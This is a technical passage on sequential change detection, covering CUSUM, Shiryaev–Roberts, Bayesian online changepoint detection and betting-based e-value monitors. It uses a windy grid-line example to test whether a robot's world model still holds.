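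An adaptive CUSUM estimates the rival from earlier observations and uses that estimate in the next ratio. The monitor fixes the estimate before the next observation arrives, so the ratio still averages 1. Wang and Xie describe a version that estimates the rival from a sliding window and updates S by Page's recursion. The window grows only like √(log γ), because roughly estimating the wind takes fewer observations than proving that there is wind.

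### A wrong model of the calm line

CUSUM's guarantee assumes that observations follow p until the change. Molloy (2020), in *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis*, gives a weaker condition that is enough for independent observations. If the likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses averages at most 1 under the true pre-change distribution, the average run length is at least exp(b).

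Suppose that right moves on the calm line actually succeed with probability 0.90, not 0.75. The average log ratio is then

0.90 × 0.236 + 0.10 × (−1.609) ≈ +0.052,

so S drifts upwards with no wind at all. With a threshold of 9.21, the first alarm comes after about 125 steps on average, although the guarantee promised at least 10,000.

A smaller error does damage that is harder to notice. If the true probability is 0.80, the log ratio averages −0.133 and S keeps returning to zero, as it should. But the ratio averages 0.80 × 1.267 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 1.053, which violates Molloy's condition. The same renewal approximation gives a run length of about 5,600, compared with 87,000 under the exact model. An error of 0.05 in one probability is thus enough to bring the run length below CUSUM's guaranteed minimum.

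Whether these are false alarms depends on what the safety proof requires. If it needs a success probability of exactly 0.75, the alarms are correct because the model is wrong. If it tolerates anything from 0.65 to 0.85, an alarm at 0.80 is unnecessary. The engineer can prevent such alarms from exceeding the guaranteed rate by putting 0.85, the tolerated value closest to the strong-wind probability of 0.95, in the denominator of the ratio. The ratios become 0.95/0.85 for a success and 0.05/0.15 for a slip, and they average at most 1 for every true probability up to 0.85. The guarantee then covers the whole tolerated range, but the time to reach 9.21 in the strong wind rises to about 182 steps. *Quickest Change Detection* calls this choice the least favourable distribution and reports that under some conditions it solves the problem for entire sets of distributions.

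Another option is to compare the data only with themselves. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a detector that splits a stream of successes and failures at every possible point and tests whether the success rates on the two sides differ. It doesn't need to be given the success rate before or after the change, and in simulations it performed comparably to a CUSUM that had both. Thresholds set for a run length of 500 gave actual run lengths between 500 and about 1,040, depending on the success rate. The detector can find only changes, so it can't detect that the calm line has had the wrong success rate since the first move.

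### A wrong guess about the wind

After a change, S rises on average only if the true distribution is closer to the rival than to the model, in the sense that

Δ = KL(truth, model) − KL(truth, rival)

is positive. For independent observations, Molloy bounds the delay by about b/Δ. If Δ is negative, S drifts downwards although the world has changed.

Suppose the monitor expects the wind to blow to the right, but it blows to the left, and right moves now succeed with probability 0.55. The average log ratio is

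0.55 × 0.236 + 0.45 × (−1.609) ≈ −0.594.

The alarm then requires an unlikely run, such as 39 successes in a row, and the average wait is tens of billions of steps, or decades at ten observations a second. S spends most of its time at zero, as it does on a calm line, even though the model is badly wrong. Adding a second recursion for a left wind fixes this. Averaging two Shiryaev–Roberts statistics, one for each direction, adds only about log(2)/0.144, or 5 steps, to the delay in the strong right wind.

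A wind from the expected side can also go undetected for a long time if it is weaker than the monitor assumes. Suppose it raises the success probability only to 0.80. The calculation for a mistaken calm line applies again, because S depends only on the observations, not on their cause. The log ratio averages −0.133 and the alarm takes about 5,600 steps, whereas a detector built for this wind needs about 1,315. A stricter limit widens the gap. Making the run length a hundred times longer adds a fixed number of steps to the delay with the right rival, but here it multiplies the delay by about 17. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) found the same tendency in calculations with normally distributed data. The procedure became more sensitive to a wrong post-change mean as the required run length rose.

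Underestimating the wind does much less harm than overestimating it. When the true probability is 0.95, a monitor built for 0.85 gains 0.093 per step and reaches the threshold after about 99 steps, while a monitor built for 0.95 would take 64. An engineer who can run only one recursion should therefore design it for the mildest wind that would invalidate the proof, even though detecting a strong wind then takes 35 more steps.

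## Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian detector starts with a probability for each possible time of change (the prior) and updates these probabilities after every observation. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts use no information about when a change is likely. The posterior probability that the world has already changed is the sum of the updated probabilities over all past times.

### Shiryaev's problem

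Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, looked for the detector with the shortest mean delay for a given probability of a false alarm. In the standard version of the problem, a calm line turns windy before each step with the same probability r, so the time of change has a geometric distribution with mean 1/r. With c_D and c_F again the costs of a step of delay and of a false alarm, and ν the first windy step, the detector should minimise

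c_D · E[(τ − ν)⁺] + c_F · P(τ < ν),

where the averages now run over the possible times of change as well as the data.

Let p be the posterior probability of wind after the latest observation. Before the next move the wind may rise, so the probability of wind becomes p + (1 − p)r, and the probability of calm becomes (1 − p)(1 − r). Their ratio is (odds + r)/(1 − r), where the odds are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then multiplies this ratio by the likelihood ratio L of the new observation:

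new odds = (odds + r)/(1 − r) · L.

The next table follows ten right moves on the line with r = 0.001, starting from odds of zero.

| Move | Outcome | Odds of wind | Probability of wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.0013 | 0.13% |
| 2 | success | 0.0029 | 0.29% |
| 3 | success | 0.0049 | 0.49% |
| 4 | success | 0.0075 | 0.74% |
| 5 | success | 0.0108 | 1.07% |
| 6 | slip | 0.0024 | 0.24% |
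| 7 | success | 0.0043 | 0.42% |
| 8 | success | 0.0067 | 0.66% |
| 9 | success | 0.0097 | 0.96% |
| 10 | success | 0.0136 | 1.34% |

After nine successes in ten moves, the probability of wind is just above 1%, because wind was so unlikely to begin with. Another 17 successes in a row would raise it above 50%, and another 30 instead of 17 would raise it above 95%. The odds divided by r approach the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic as r approaches zero.

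### Why a fixed threshold is optimal

The geometric prior has no memory, and the observations are independent before and after the change. The best decision therefore depends on the past only through p. If J(p) is the lowest expected future cost when the probability of wind is p, then

J(p) = min{ c_F(1 − p), c_D · p + E[J(next p)] }.

The first term is the expected loss from raising an alarm now, which falls linearly to zero at p = 1. The second is the expected loss from waiting for another observation, which is a concave function of p, as *Quickest Change Detection* explains. Waiting has the higher expected loss at p = 1 and the lower one at p = 0, unless the penalty for a false alarm is very small. The loss from waiting minus the loss from an alarm is also concave, so it can change sign only once between these points. The best rule is to wait while p is below the crossing point and raise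 the alarm when p is at or above it.

The costs determine where the crossing lies. In the earlier cost example, with one change per 100,000 steps, the best run length was about 720,000. Multiplying that by r gives threshold odds of 7.2, or a posterior probability of about 0.88.

A threshold also limits false alarms. If the monitor raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a change reaches 1 − α, the probability that the change has not yet happened is at most α. Averaged over all runs, this means P(τ < ν) ≤ α, where τ is the alarm time and ν is the change time. A threshold of 0.95 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%.

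*Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2020) extends the exact result to systems that the monitor observes only through noisy measurements. For more general dependent data, the posterior threshold is optimal only in the limit of small α. *Quickest Change Detection* gives the delay in this limit as

log(1/α) / (D + |log(1 − r)|),

where D is again the KL divergence per step. For α = 0.05 and r = 0.001, this comes to 21 steps in the strong wind, which is much too optimistic. The limit leaves out the evidence needed to overcome the low prior probability of a change, which is about log(1/r), or 6.9 nats. Including it raises the estimate to about 68 steps.

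### What a wrong change rate does

The 5% limit holds only if changes arrive at the assumed rate. The next table varies the assumed rate while keeping the true rate at 0.001 and the posterior threshold at 0.95. The figures are approximate because they ignore how far the odds overshoot the threshold.

| Assumed rate r | Mean steps to a false alarm if the line stays calm | Delay in the strong wind | Probability of a false alarm before the change |
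|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 49 steps | 34% |
| 0.001 | 19,000 | 68 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 190,000 | 84 | 0.5% |
| 0.00001 | 1,900,000 | 100 | 0.05% |

Assuming a change rate ten times too low adds about 16 steps of detection delay, while assuming one ten times too high raises the false-alarm probability from 5% to about a third. If an engineer assumes one change in 1,000 steps and the wind rises only once in 100,000, more than 80% of runs end in a false alarm. This is a reason to err towards a low rate, at least when the added delay is acceptable.

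A wrong success probability also causes too many false alarms. If the rate is right but the calm success probability is 0.80 instead of 0.75, more than 10% of runs would have a false alarm before the change, which is over the limit.

The geometric prior also assumes that the wind is certain to rise eventually. If the observations carried no information, the posterior would still pass 95% after 2,995 steps, just because of the time elapsed. Something close to this can happen when a change is so mild that D is smaller than |log(1 − r)|.

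Engineers who do not trust their prior can still use the statistic and set its threshold by the average run length. Halme and Koivunen (2026) did this in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulating normally distributed data whose mean rose from 0 to 0.5. They compared CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and two versions of Shiryaev's detector (r = 1/1000 and r = 1/50), all set to an average run length of 1,000. Shiryaev–Roberts and both versions of Shiryaev's detector outperformed CUSUM when the change came late.

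### Tracking the run length

Shiryaev's detector works only if we know how the wind affects the moves. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that estimates this effect from the data and allows any number of changes. It divides the stream into segments, each with its own unknown parameters, and tracks the run length ℓ, the number of observations since the latest change. Around the same time, Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, derived an equivalent method that tracks the time of the latest change instead.

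The method keeps a weight for every possible run length. When a new observation arrives, it

1. computes the probability π(ℓ) of this observation for each run length, using only the last ℓ observations;
2. multiplies the weight of ℓ by π(ℓ) · (1 − H), which gives the new weight of ℓ + 1, for the case in which the segment continues;
3. adds up weight × π(ℓ) × H over all ℓ, which gives the weight of run length 0, for the case in which a new segment is about to begin;
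4. divides all the weights by their total, so that they become probabilities.

H is the hazard rate, the probability that a segment ends at this point if it has lasted this long. It may depend on the segment's age, which would suit a floor that wears out. If segment lengths are geometric, H is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the mean length. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to streams of images, recommends a constant rate when nothing is known about when changes occur. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 for measurements from a drilled well and for daily stock returns, and λ = 1,000 weeks for coal-mine explosions. Their plots show the run length dropping at abrupt jumps in the well data, but they did not measure false alarms or detection delays.

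On the line, each segment can have its own success probability, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. After s successes in ℓ moves to the right within a segment, the predicted probability of another success is (s + 1)/(ℓ + 2). This is 1/2 at the start of a segment and 21/22 after 20 straight successes.

Suppose 225 of 300 right moves succeed, and then 20 succeed in a row. Those 20 successes have probability 1/21 if a new segment began with them, about 13 times their probability if the old segment continued. With a hazard rate of H = 0.001, the odds of a change at that point against no change are only about 0.013. After 40 successes in a row, the factor is about 1,200, so the odds are about even (1.2) with H = 0.001 but 12 to 1 in favor of a change with H = 0.01.

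A monitor should base its alarm on the total probability of all short runs, or on the probability of any change since launch. The probability of run length 0 alone is not a usable signal, because steps 2 and 3 split every weight in the same proportion. With a constant hazard rate, it therefore always equals H, whatever the data. To test a world model, the monitor can use the model's own probabilities for the first segment and learn the probabilities for later segments from the data.

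### Keeping the computation small

The number of possible run lengths grows by one per step. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable ones once their total probability falls below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴. This reduces the average work per step to the order of the expected run length, which is still large if the wind changes only once in 100,000 steps.

Fearnhead and Liu discard candidate change times at random, while keeping the expected weights correct and limiting the error of each pruning step. In an analysis of human chromosome 1, their method kept an average of 117 candidates, compared with more than 3,500 for the exact calculation. But small errors can add up, because a discarded time can't return if later data support it. In one simulated example, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per pruning step led to an average error of 0.013 in the cumulative distribution of the latest change time.

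In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) instead merge neighbouring candidate times into intervals, so every past time keeps some probability while the computation per step stays constant. They merge intervals that have low probability and similar estimates of what the data look like after the change. On simulated data, this gave a more accurate posterior for the time of change than merging by probability alone. They also applied the method to records of requests to large language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

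*Bagel* looks for a single change and takes into account that monitoring is still going on. An early change would probably have caused an alarm already, so the prior should give early times less weight as the run goes on. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the prior probability of a change constant over time and tune the alarm threshold on data without a change. The value of that probability then no longer affects the alarms, although the prior for the time of the change still does. For a world model, an engineer can generate the tuning data by simulating the model.

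### Uses of the posterior

A CUSUM alarm shows that the evidence has crossed a threshold, while a Bayesian posterior also gives a probability for each possible time of change. These probabilities help an engineer decide which part of a robot's log to distrust. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) describes a method for analyzing complete data sets. When there is a single change, the method's error in locating it shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, as long as the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

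The posterior can also be used to average the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a forecast that adapts to the change. *ARCADE* (2025) uses a related idea for robot control. At each step it compares two explanations, that the robot's dynamics are unchanged or that they have just changed. Under the second explanation, it gives less weight to what it has learned but does not discard it completely. The controller can then keep working with an updated model, but a safety proof for the old model does not automatically cover the new one.

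Finally, the robot can use the posterior directly to decide whether to continue. If the probability of wind is 0.3 and continuing in the wind would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from continuing is 30, which the robot can compare with the loss from stopping.

### Guarantees and robust variants

These uses depend on the prior and the segment model. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that researchers had seldom analysed the method's false-alarm rate and delay before a restarted version appeared. The restarted version runs a separate forecaster from each possible starting time and restarts when the weight shifts away from the oldest forecaster. According to *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), it raises no false alarm with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ.

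*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the restarted version to systems with several possible outcomes per step and bounds the delay with the same probability. Its guarantees require a tuning parameter that meets one condition for false alarms and another for delay. They also assume that outcome probabilities stay constant within each segment, so they don't cover a slowly strengthening wind.

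A single faulty reading can also look like overwhelming evidence of a change. Under a normal distribution, a reading six standard deviations from the mean has e⁻¹⁸ times the density of a reading at the mean. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) presented the first robust version of the online method, which limits the influence of such outliers. This version is slow because it needs numerical approximations for every run length at every step.

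*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) avoids these approximations by comparing the slopes of log densities instead of the densities, and uses weights to limit the effect of outliers. Its method was more than ten times faster. On Dow Jones data from the day of the "Twitter flash crash" in April 2013, the standard method found three false changes and the robust one found none. The slopes exist only for continuous measurements, such as a robot's position, so the method does not apply to counts of successes and slips. A robust monitor may also react later to a real fault that first appears as a few extreme readings.

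### When the true world is not on the list

Suppose a monitor considers only two descriptions of the line, calm (success probability 0.75) and strong wind (0.95), and gives them equal probability at the start. The agent then makes 200 right moves, of which 170 succeed. The log likelihood ratio of wind to calm is

170 × 0.236 − 30 × 1.609 ≈ −8.1,

so the posterior probability that the line is calm is 99.97%. Yet on a calm line, 170 or more successes would occur with a probability of only about 0.04%. The true success probability is probably near 0.85, which is not on the list.

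Bayes' rule compares the listed models only with one another. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the listed model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if that model is badly wrong. The same arithmetic governs CUSUM's drift under a wrong rival. More data therefore increase confidence in the wrong model. If the agent keeps succeeding 85% of the time, the odds against calm shrink by another factor of about 3,300 over the next 200 moves.

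A longer list of candidate models helps if one of them is close to the truth. A model with a success probability of 0.85, for example, would have 385 times the likelihood of the calm model. Fearnhead and Liu allow several models for each segment, and *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection* (2018) tracks the probabilities of the model and the run length together. But the engineer still has to think of the right model in advance.

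A broader alternative model treats the success probability as unknown, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Its likelihood on these 200 moves is about 24 times that of the calm model, so it would expose the error even if no one had guessed 0.85. It still assumes that every move has the same success probability, so none of the listed models include a wind that blows in only some of the cells.

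## Betting against the model with e-values and test martingales

The likelihood ratio is one example of a more general kind of evidence, which works like money. Before each observation, a gambler stakes their whole wealth on a bet that assigns a payoff e(x) ≥ 0 to every possible outcome x. If x occurs, their wealth is multiplied by e(x). The bet is fair if

Σ p(x) · e(x) ≤ 1

for every distribution p that the model allows at that step. Statisticians call such a payoff an e-value. If the model is right, fair bets don't make money on average, so a gambler who gets rich is evidence that the model is wrong.

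The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can choose each bet in light of everything observed so far. After t steps, the wealth W is the product of t payoffs. This running wealth is a test martingale. (Strictly, a martingale keeps its average. Under a robust model the average may also fall, and textbooks then speak of a supermartingale.)

If the model allows only a single distribution p, the likelihood ratio q/p is a fair bet for any rival q. Conversely, any bet e whose payoffs average exactly 1 under p is the likelihood ratio for the rival q(x) = e(x) · p(x). Suppose right moves on the line succeed with probability 0.75, and a bet pays 1.2 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. The average payoff is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the implied rival is a wind under which 90% of right moves succeed.

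### Ville's inequality

At any one step, a nonnegative wealth with an average of at most 1 is at least 1/α with probability at most α. A monitor needs the same limit for all steps together. Jean Ville proved it in 1939:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the model is right.

For the proof, let the gambler stop betting as soon as their wealth reaches 1/α. Not betting is the same as placing a bet that pays 1 whatever happens, which is fair, so the average wealth at step n is still at most 1. In every run in which the wealth has reached 1/α by step n, the gambler still holds at least that much. Therefore

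1 ≥ E[wealth at step n] ≥ (1/α) · P(wealth reached 1/α by step n).

The probability on the right is at most α for every n, so it is at most α for the whole run.

A monitor that raises the alarm at a wealth of 1/α is therefore valid at level α. The threshold is 20 for α = 0.05 and 1,000 for α = 0.001. The proof doesn't require independent observations, and the gambler can choose the bets by any method, including a neural network, as long as each bet is fair and fixed before the observation arrives. Poorly chosen bets delay the alarm but can't raise the false-alarm probability above α.

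### Why the logarithm of wealth matters

The robust model of the line allows right moves to succeed with any probability from 0.65 to 0.85, so a bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is fair. In the strong wind, where 95% of right moves succeed, the average payoff is 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12, so the expected wealth grows by 12% per move. But the gambler loses everything at the first slip, so this growth comes from a few runs in which the gambler becomes very rich. Reaching a wealth of 20, which raises the alarm, takes 19 successes in a row. This happens in only 38% of runs, and in the other 62% the alarm never comes.

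The logarithm of the wealth is a sum of terms log e(x), one per step. If the agent always moves right in a steady wind, the law of large numbers says that the average term approaches

g = Σ q(x) · log e(x),

where q is the true distribution. This is the growth rate of the bet. If g is positive, the wealth grows roughly like exp(g · t) and reaches 1/α after about log(1/α)/g steps. If it is negative, the wealth shrinks towards zero.

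Kurečka and colleagues use the example of a bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip. Its average payoff under the model is highest when the success probability is 0.85, and even then it is only 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, its growth rate is

0.95 × log 1.1 + 0.05 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.045,

and the alarm at α = 0.05 comes after about 67 steps.

The ruinous bet improves if the gambler risks only two thirds of their wealth each time. A success multiplies the wealth by 1/3 + (2/3)/0.85 ≈ 1.118, and a slip by 1/3. These payoffs equal 0.95/0.85 and 0.05/0.15, the same ratios that made CUSUM's guarantee cover the whole tolerated range. The wealth's growth rate is the divergence of 0.051 found earlier, so the alarm comes after about 59 steps.

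No fair bet grows faster in this wind. Write p* for the distribution with success probability 0.85. For any fair bet e,

Σ q log e − Σ q log(q/p*) = Σ q log(e · p*/q) ≤ log Σ p* · e ≤ 0.

The first inequality is Jensen's, and the second holds because e is fair under p*.

### Projection onto the allowed set

With more than two outcomes, it is less obvious which allowed distribution belongs in the denominator. The answer is the p* in the allowed set with the smallest divergence KL(q, p*), known as the reverse information projection of q. If the set is convex, the bet q/p* is fair under all of it. To see why, move p* a small distance ε towards another allowed distribution p. The divergence changes by about

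ε · (1 − Σ p(x) · q(x)/p*(x)).

Since p* already has the smallest divergence, this change can't be negative, so the bet's average payoff under p is at most 1.

When the model gives an interval for each probability, the projection divides q by a constant and moves any value outside its interval to the nearest end. The constant makes the results add up to 1. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for every fair bet there is a projection bet that pays at least as much on every outcome. For example, raising both payoffs of the 1.1 and 0.4 bet by 0.5% gives the projection bet for a wind with success probability 0.94.

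If the gambler's estimate q lies inside the allowed set, p* equals q and the bet pays 1 on every outcome, so the gambler's wealth doesn't change. A simpler construction, which Kurečka and colleagues call scaling, divides any set of payoffs by their highest average under the model. Starting from the likelihood ratio of the strong wind to 0.75, scaling gives payoffs of 1.145 and 0.181 and an alarm after about 70 steps instead of 59. A gambler who uses scaling with a correct estimate of 0.80 loses 0.019 nats per step, even though the world fits the model.

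### Learning the intervals

Engineers usually estimate a robust model's intervals from data, and the problem of repeated looks can arise while they collect it. A common procedure samples the system, computes confidence intervals, and takes more samples if the resulting safety bounds are too wide. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but here the sample size depends on the data. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) find that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs in most earlier work on this kind of model checking.

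Engineers use confidence sequences, which are intervals that contain the true value at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee lets engineers stop sampling whenever they like. One way to construct the intervals is to run a separate gambler against each candidate success probability and keep the candidates whose gambler has not yet reached a wealth of 1/δ. If three quarters of right moves succeed, and each gambler mixes over all rival success probabilities with equal weight, about 250 moves are enough to rule out everything outside 0.65 to 0.85 at δ = 0.05. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

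If all the intervals simultaneously contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, and the monitor is valid at level α, then the probability of an alarm is at most α + δ if the world has not changed since the measurements.

### When a wider class of evidence is needed

Some hypotheses leave a gambler with no useful bets. Suppose the hypothesis is that the success probability is constant but can be any value between 0 and 1. A bet must then be fair for probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, so neither payoff can exceed 1, and the gambler's wealth can never grow.

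Data can still provide evidence against this hypothesis. For example, a constant probability explains ten moves of alternating successes and slips poorly. Under a rival hypothesis, the first outcome is a fair coin toss and each later outcome differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. The rival gives the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁹, while the best constant probability, 0.5, gives it 0.5¹⁰, so the sequence is about 198 times as probable under the rival.

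This quotient is an e-process. Whatever the true constant is, the quotient is at most the likelihood ratio of the rival to that constant, which is a test martingale. Ville's inequality therefore applies, and the alarm threshold is still 1/α. In general, a nonnegative process is an e-process if, for each distribution in the hypothesis, it never exceeds some test martingale for that distribution. This martingale can differ between distributions, whereas the gambler's wealth has to be a test martingale under all of them at once.

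The robust model doesn't need the wider class, because it lets the success probability change from step to step. Kurečka and colleagues prove this for polytopic models, whose allowed sets are convex with finitely many corners. Models that give intervals are polytopic. For every valid monitor of a polytopic model, some betting monitor raises the alarm at least as early on every history the model allows.

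The proof uses a general theorem about hypotheses that still hold if the world switches from one allowed behaviour to another midway. A ticket that pays 1/α if the given monitor ever raises an alarm illustrates the idea more directly. After each history, the ticket's price is the highest expected payout that any allowed world could produce from that point.

1. At the start, the price is at most 1, because the monitor is valid.
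2. Under an allowed distribution, the price can't rise on average. If it could, a world that used this distribution for the next step and the worst continuation afterwards would have had a higher expected payout than the price already reflects.
3. At the alarm, the price is 1/α.

The price is therefore the wealth of a gambler making fair bets, and it reaches the threshold by the time the monitor raises its alarm. Computing the price would mean searching through all possible futures, so the theorem justifies using betting monitors but doesn't give engineers a practical way to choose the bets.

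The second step fails if the success probability must be constant. A floor on which right moves succeed with probability 0.65 for 500 steps and 0.85 for the next 500 fits the robust model but not the hypothesis that the probability is constant. An engineer who wants to detect such a change needs an e-process. But if the safety proof only requires the probability to stay in the interval at every step, the robust model is the right hypothesis to test.

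### Learning the bets

The best bet depends on the true distribution, which the gambler has to estimate. Fields, Javidi and Shekhar (2025), in *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains*, test a single known Markov chain, that is, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Their test estimates the transition probabilities from past observations and uses them in the numerator of the next likelihood ratio. The false-alarm limit holds for any estimator. For good estimators, the expected detection time is at most of order

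log(1/(αD)) / D,

where D is the KL divergence per step, averaged over the states in proportion to how often the real chain visits them. The bound assumes that the chain keeps returning to every state, and that no transition is more than a fixed factor more likely than in the model. Learning the probabilities costs evidence, and for m states the bound on this cost grows like (m(m − 1)/2) · log t.

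Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, test a whole set of chains, each with fixed transition probabilities. Because these probabilities can't change during a run, the natural tool is an e-process. At each step, the test finds the chain in the set that fits the observed transitions best and measures how badly even that chain fits. If N(x) is the number of departures from state x so far, the alarm comes when this misfit reaches

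log(1/α) + (m − 1) · Σ log(e · (1 + N(x)/(m − 1))),

where the sum runs over all m states and e is Euler's number. The second term allows for the fact that estimated probabilities always fit the data better than the true ones.

Sethi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected detection time of any valid test that is certain to detect the change. Its main term is log(1/α)/D, where D is now the divergence from the closest chain in the set, and their test matches this term as α approaches zero. The method also works for sets that aren't made of intervals. For example, they test whether the dynamics of Mountain Car, a standard control problem, are linear in given features, as some learning algorithms assume. The evidence against linearity grew fastest with three features and more slowly with five or seven.

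At practical values of α, the second term of the threshold can dominate. In one example, an agent on a line of 13 cells chooses left 90% of the time, and the test uses only the sequence of cells. In the wind, the agent moves right half the time, whereas the robust model allows 20% to 40%. The divergence is 0.020 per step, so the main term of the lower bound is about 147 steps at α = 0.05. But the threshold grows to over 1,000 nats, so the test needs about 52,000 steps. If the test also used the fact that only two cells can follow each cell, it would still need about 4,500.

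### Sharing evidence between cells

Much of this cost comes from learning the wind separately in every cell. Kurečka and colleagues reduce it by describing each transition with a few features, such as the model's predicted probability and the coordinate of the next cell. The vector θ has one parameter for each feature. Each outcome gets the weight exp(features · θ), and the projection turns these weights into a fair bet. If θ gives more weight to higher coordinates, the gambler bets on moves to the right in every cell.

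To learn θ, the monitor draws 300 random values and gives each its own gambler with 1/300 of the starting wealth. It raises the alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches 1/α. As with the mixture detector for three winds, the false-alarm limit still holds, and splitting the wealth lowers its logarithm by at most log 300 ≈ 5.7 nats compared with giving it all to the best gambler.

If the gamblers cover all values of θ, weighted by a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the monitor's log-wealth after T steps falls short of that of any fixed θ by at most

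|θ|²/(2σ²) + d · log(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

where d is the number of features and B their largest absolute value. This grows only with log T, so for very small α the delay approaches that of the best fixed θ. For the line it is loose. With two features, coordinates up to 13, σ = 1 and T = 350, the bound is at least 19 nats, whereas the detection times in the next table suggest an actual loss of about 3.

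The table gives the approximate average number of steps to an alarm on the 13-cell line, with the robust model, α = 0.05 and an agent that chooses left 90% of the time.

| Monitor | With the best fixed parameters | While learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, given the true probabilities | 130 | – |
| Coordinate features | 175 | 350 |
| Score-based | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition by transition | – | 2,100 |

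The growth rates explain the first and last rows. The best bet gains 0.021 nats per left move and 0.051 per right move. For this agent the average is 0.024, so the expected time to an alarm is about 124 steps. Over 2,100 steps the ideal monitor would accumulate about 50 nats, although an alarm requires only 3. The transition-by-transition monitor, a version of the test by Fields and colleagues adapted to robust models, accumulates less because it has to estimate 26 separate probabilities. The score-based monitor has much less to estimate, but its best bets are weaker because it uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome.

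### Results on other systems

Kurečka and colleagues also tested the monitors on 925 cases from 23 environments, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps per case. Eighteen environments are standard Markov chains, such as communication protocols. They distorted the probabilities in these chains in nine ways to produce wrong models. The other five environments are grid worlds with a wind that the model leaves out. Some models give exact probabilities, and others allow a margin of 0.05 or 0.1, either absolute or relative to each probability.

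The model was exactly right in 90 cases, and the world stayed within the allowed margins in another 58. The false-alarm rate was below 5% in all 148 cases.

Excluding the 90 cases with an exact model, the ideal monitor raised an alarm in 210,221 of 250,500 runs. Of those alarms, the monitor with learned parameters missed 5.0%, the score-based monitor 15.8%, and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5%. In this comparison, the monitor with learned parameters used only features of the predicted probabilities, not coordinates. It was faster than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of the runs and slower in 11.6%, with ties in most of the rest. It was faster than the transition-by-transition monitor in 20.4% and slower in 12.0%. The transition-by-transition monitor is competitive on small systems that revisit the same states often.

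In the grid worlds, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the monitor detected the wind. With coordinates, it detected the wind in 5.6 times as many runs as the transition-by-transition monitor did, while a version of the test by Sethi and colleagues never detected it. But the wind in these worlds always blows in one direction, which is the kind of error that coordinates can express. The result shows how much well-chosen features can help, but coordinates may not help detect an unrelated fault.

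Projection helped the score-based monitor most. It was faster with projection than with scaling in 77.2% of the runs and slower in 5.0%, though the scaled version made detections in more runs. For the monitor with learned parameters, the two constructions performed almost equally well. Computation time should not be an obstacle in most applications, since the slowest monitor took 6.5 milliseconds per step on a system with up to 125 possible next states.

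### Restarting the bet at every step

In all these tests the model was wrong from the first step. If the wind rises later, a single gambler has the same problem as a single running sum, because always betting on the strong wind loses money during the calm. A gambler who bets on an estimate from all past data, using the projection, avoids most of this loss by not betting while the estimate lies within the allowed range. But if the wind rises after 1,000 calm right moves, the gambler doesn't start to bet again until the estimate passes 0.85, which takes another 1,000 right moves in the wind.

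Shin and colleagues solve this by sending in a new gambler at every step, each with a wealth of 1. If all of them place the same bet at each step, their total wealth M follows the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, with the payoff e(x) in place of the likelihood ratio. CUSUM works with fair bets in the same way. Both statistics are e-detectors, which Shin and colleagues define by the condition

E∞[M at time τ] ≤ E∞[τ]

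for every rule τ for when to stop and every distribution allowed before the change.

The total wealth meets this condition because each gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops, and τ gamblers have entered by time τ. As in the proof for Shiryaev–Roberts, an alarm threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A. Here the guarantee holds even if the success probability varies between 0.65 and 0.85. At 0.75, the best bet for the strong wind loses about 8% of the total wealth per step on average, so false alarms are rarer than the guarantee requires.

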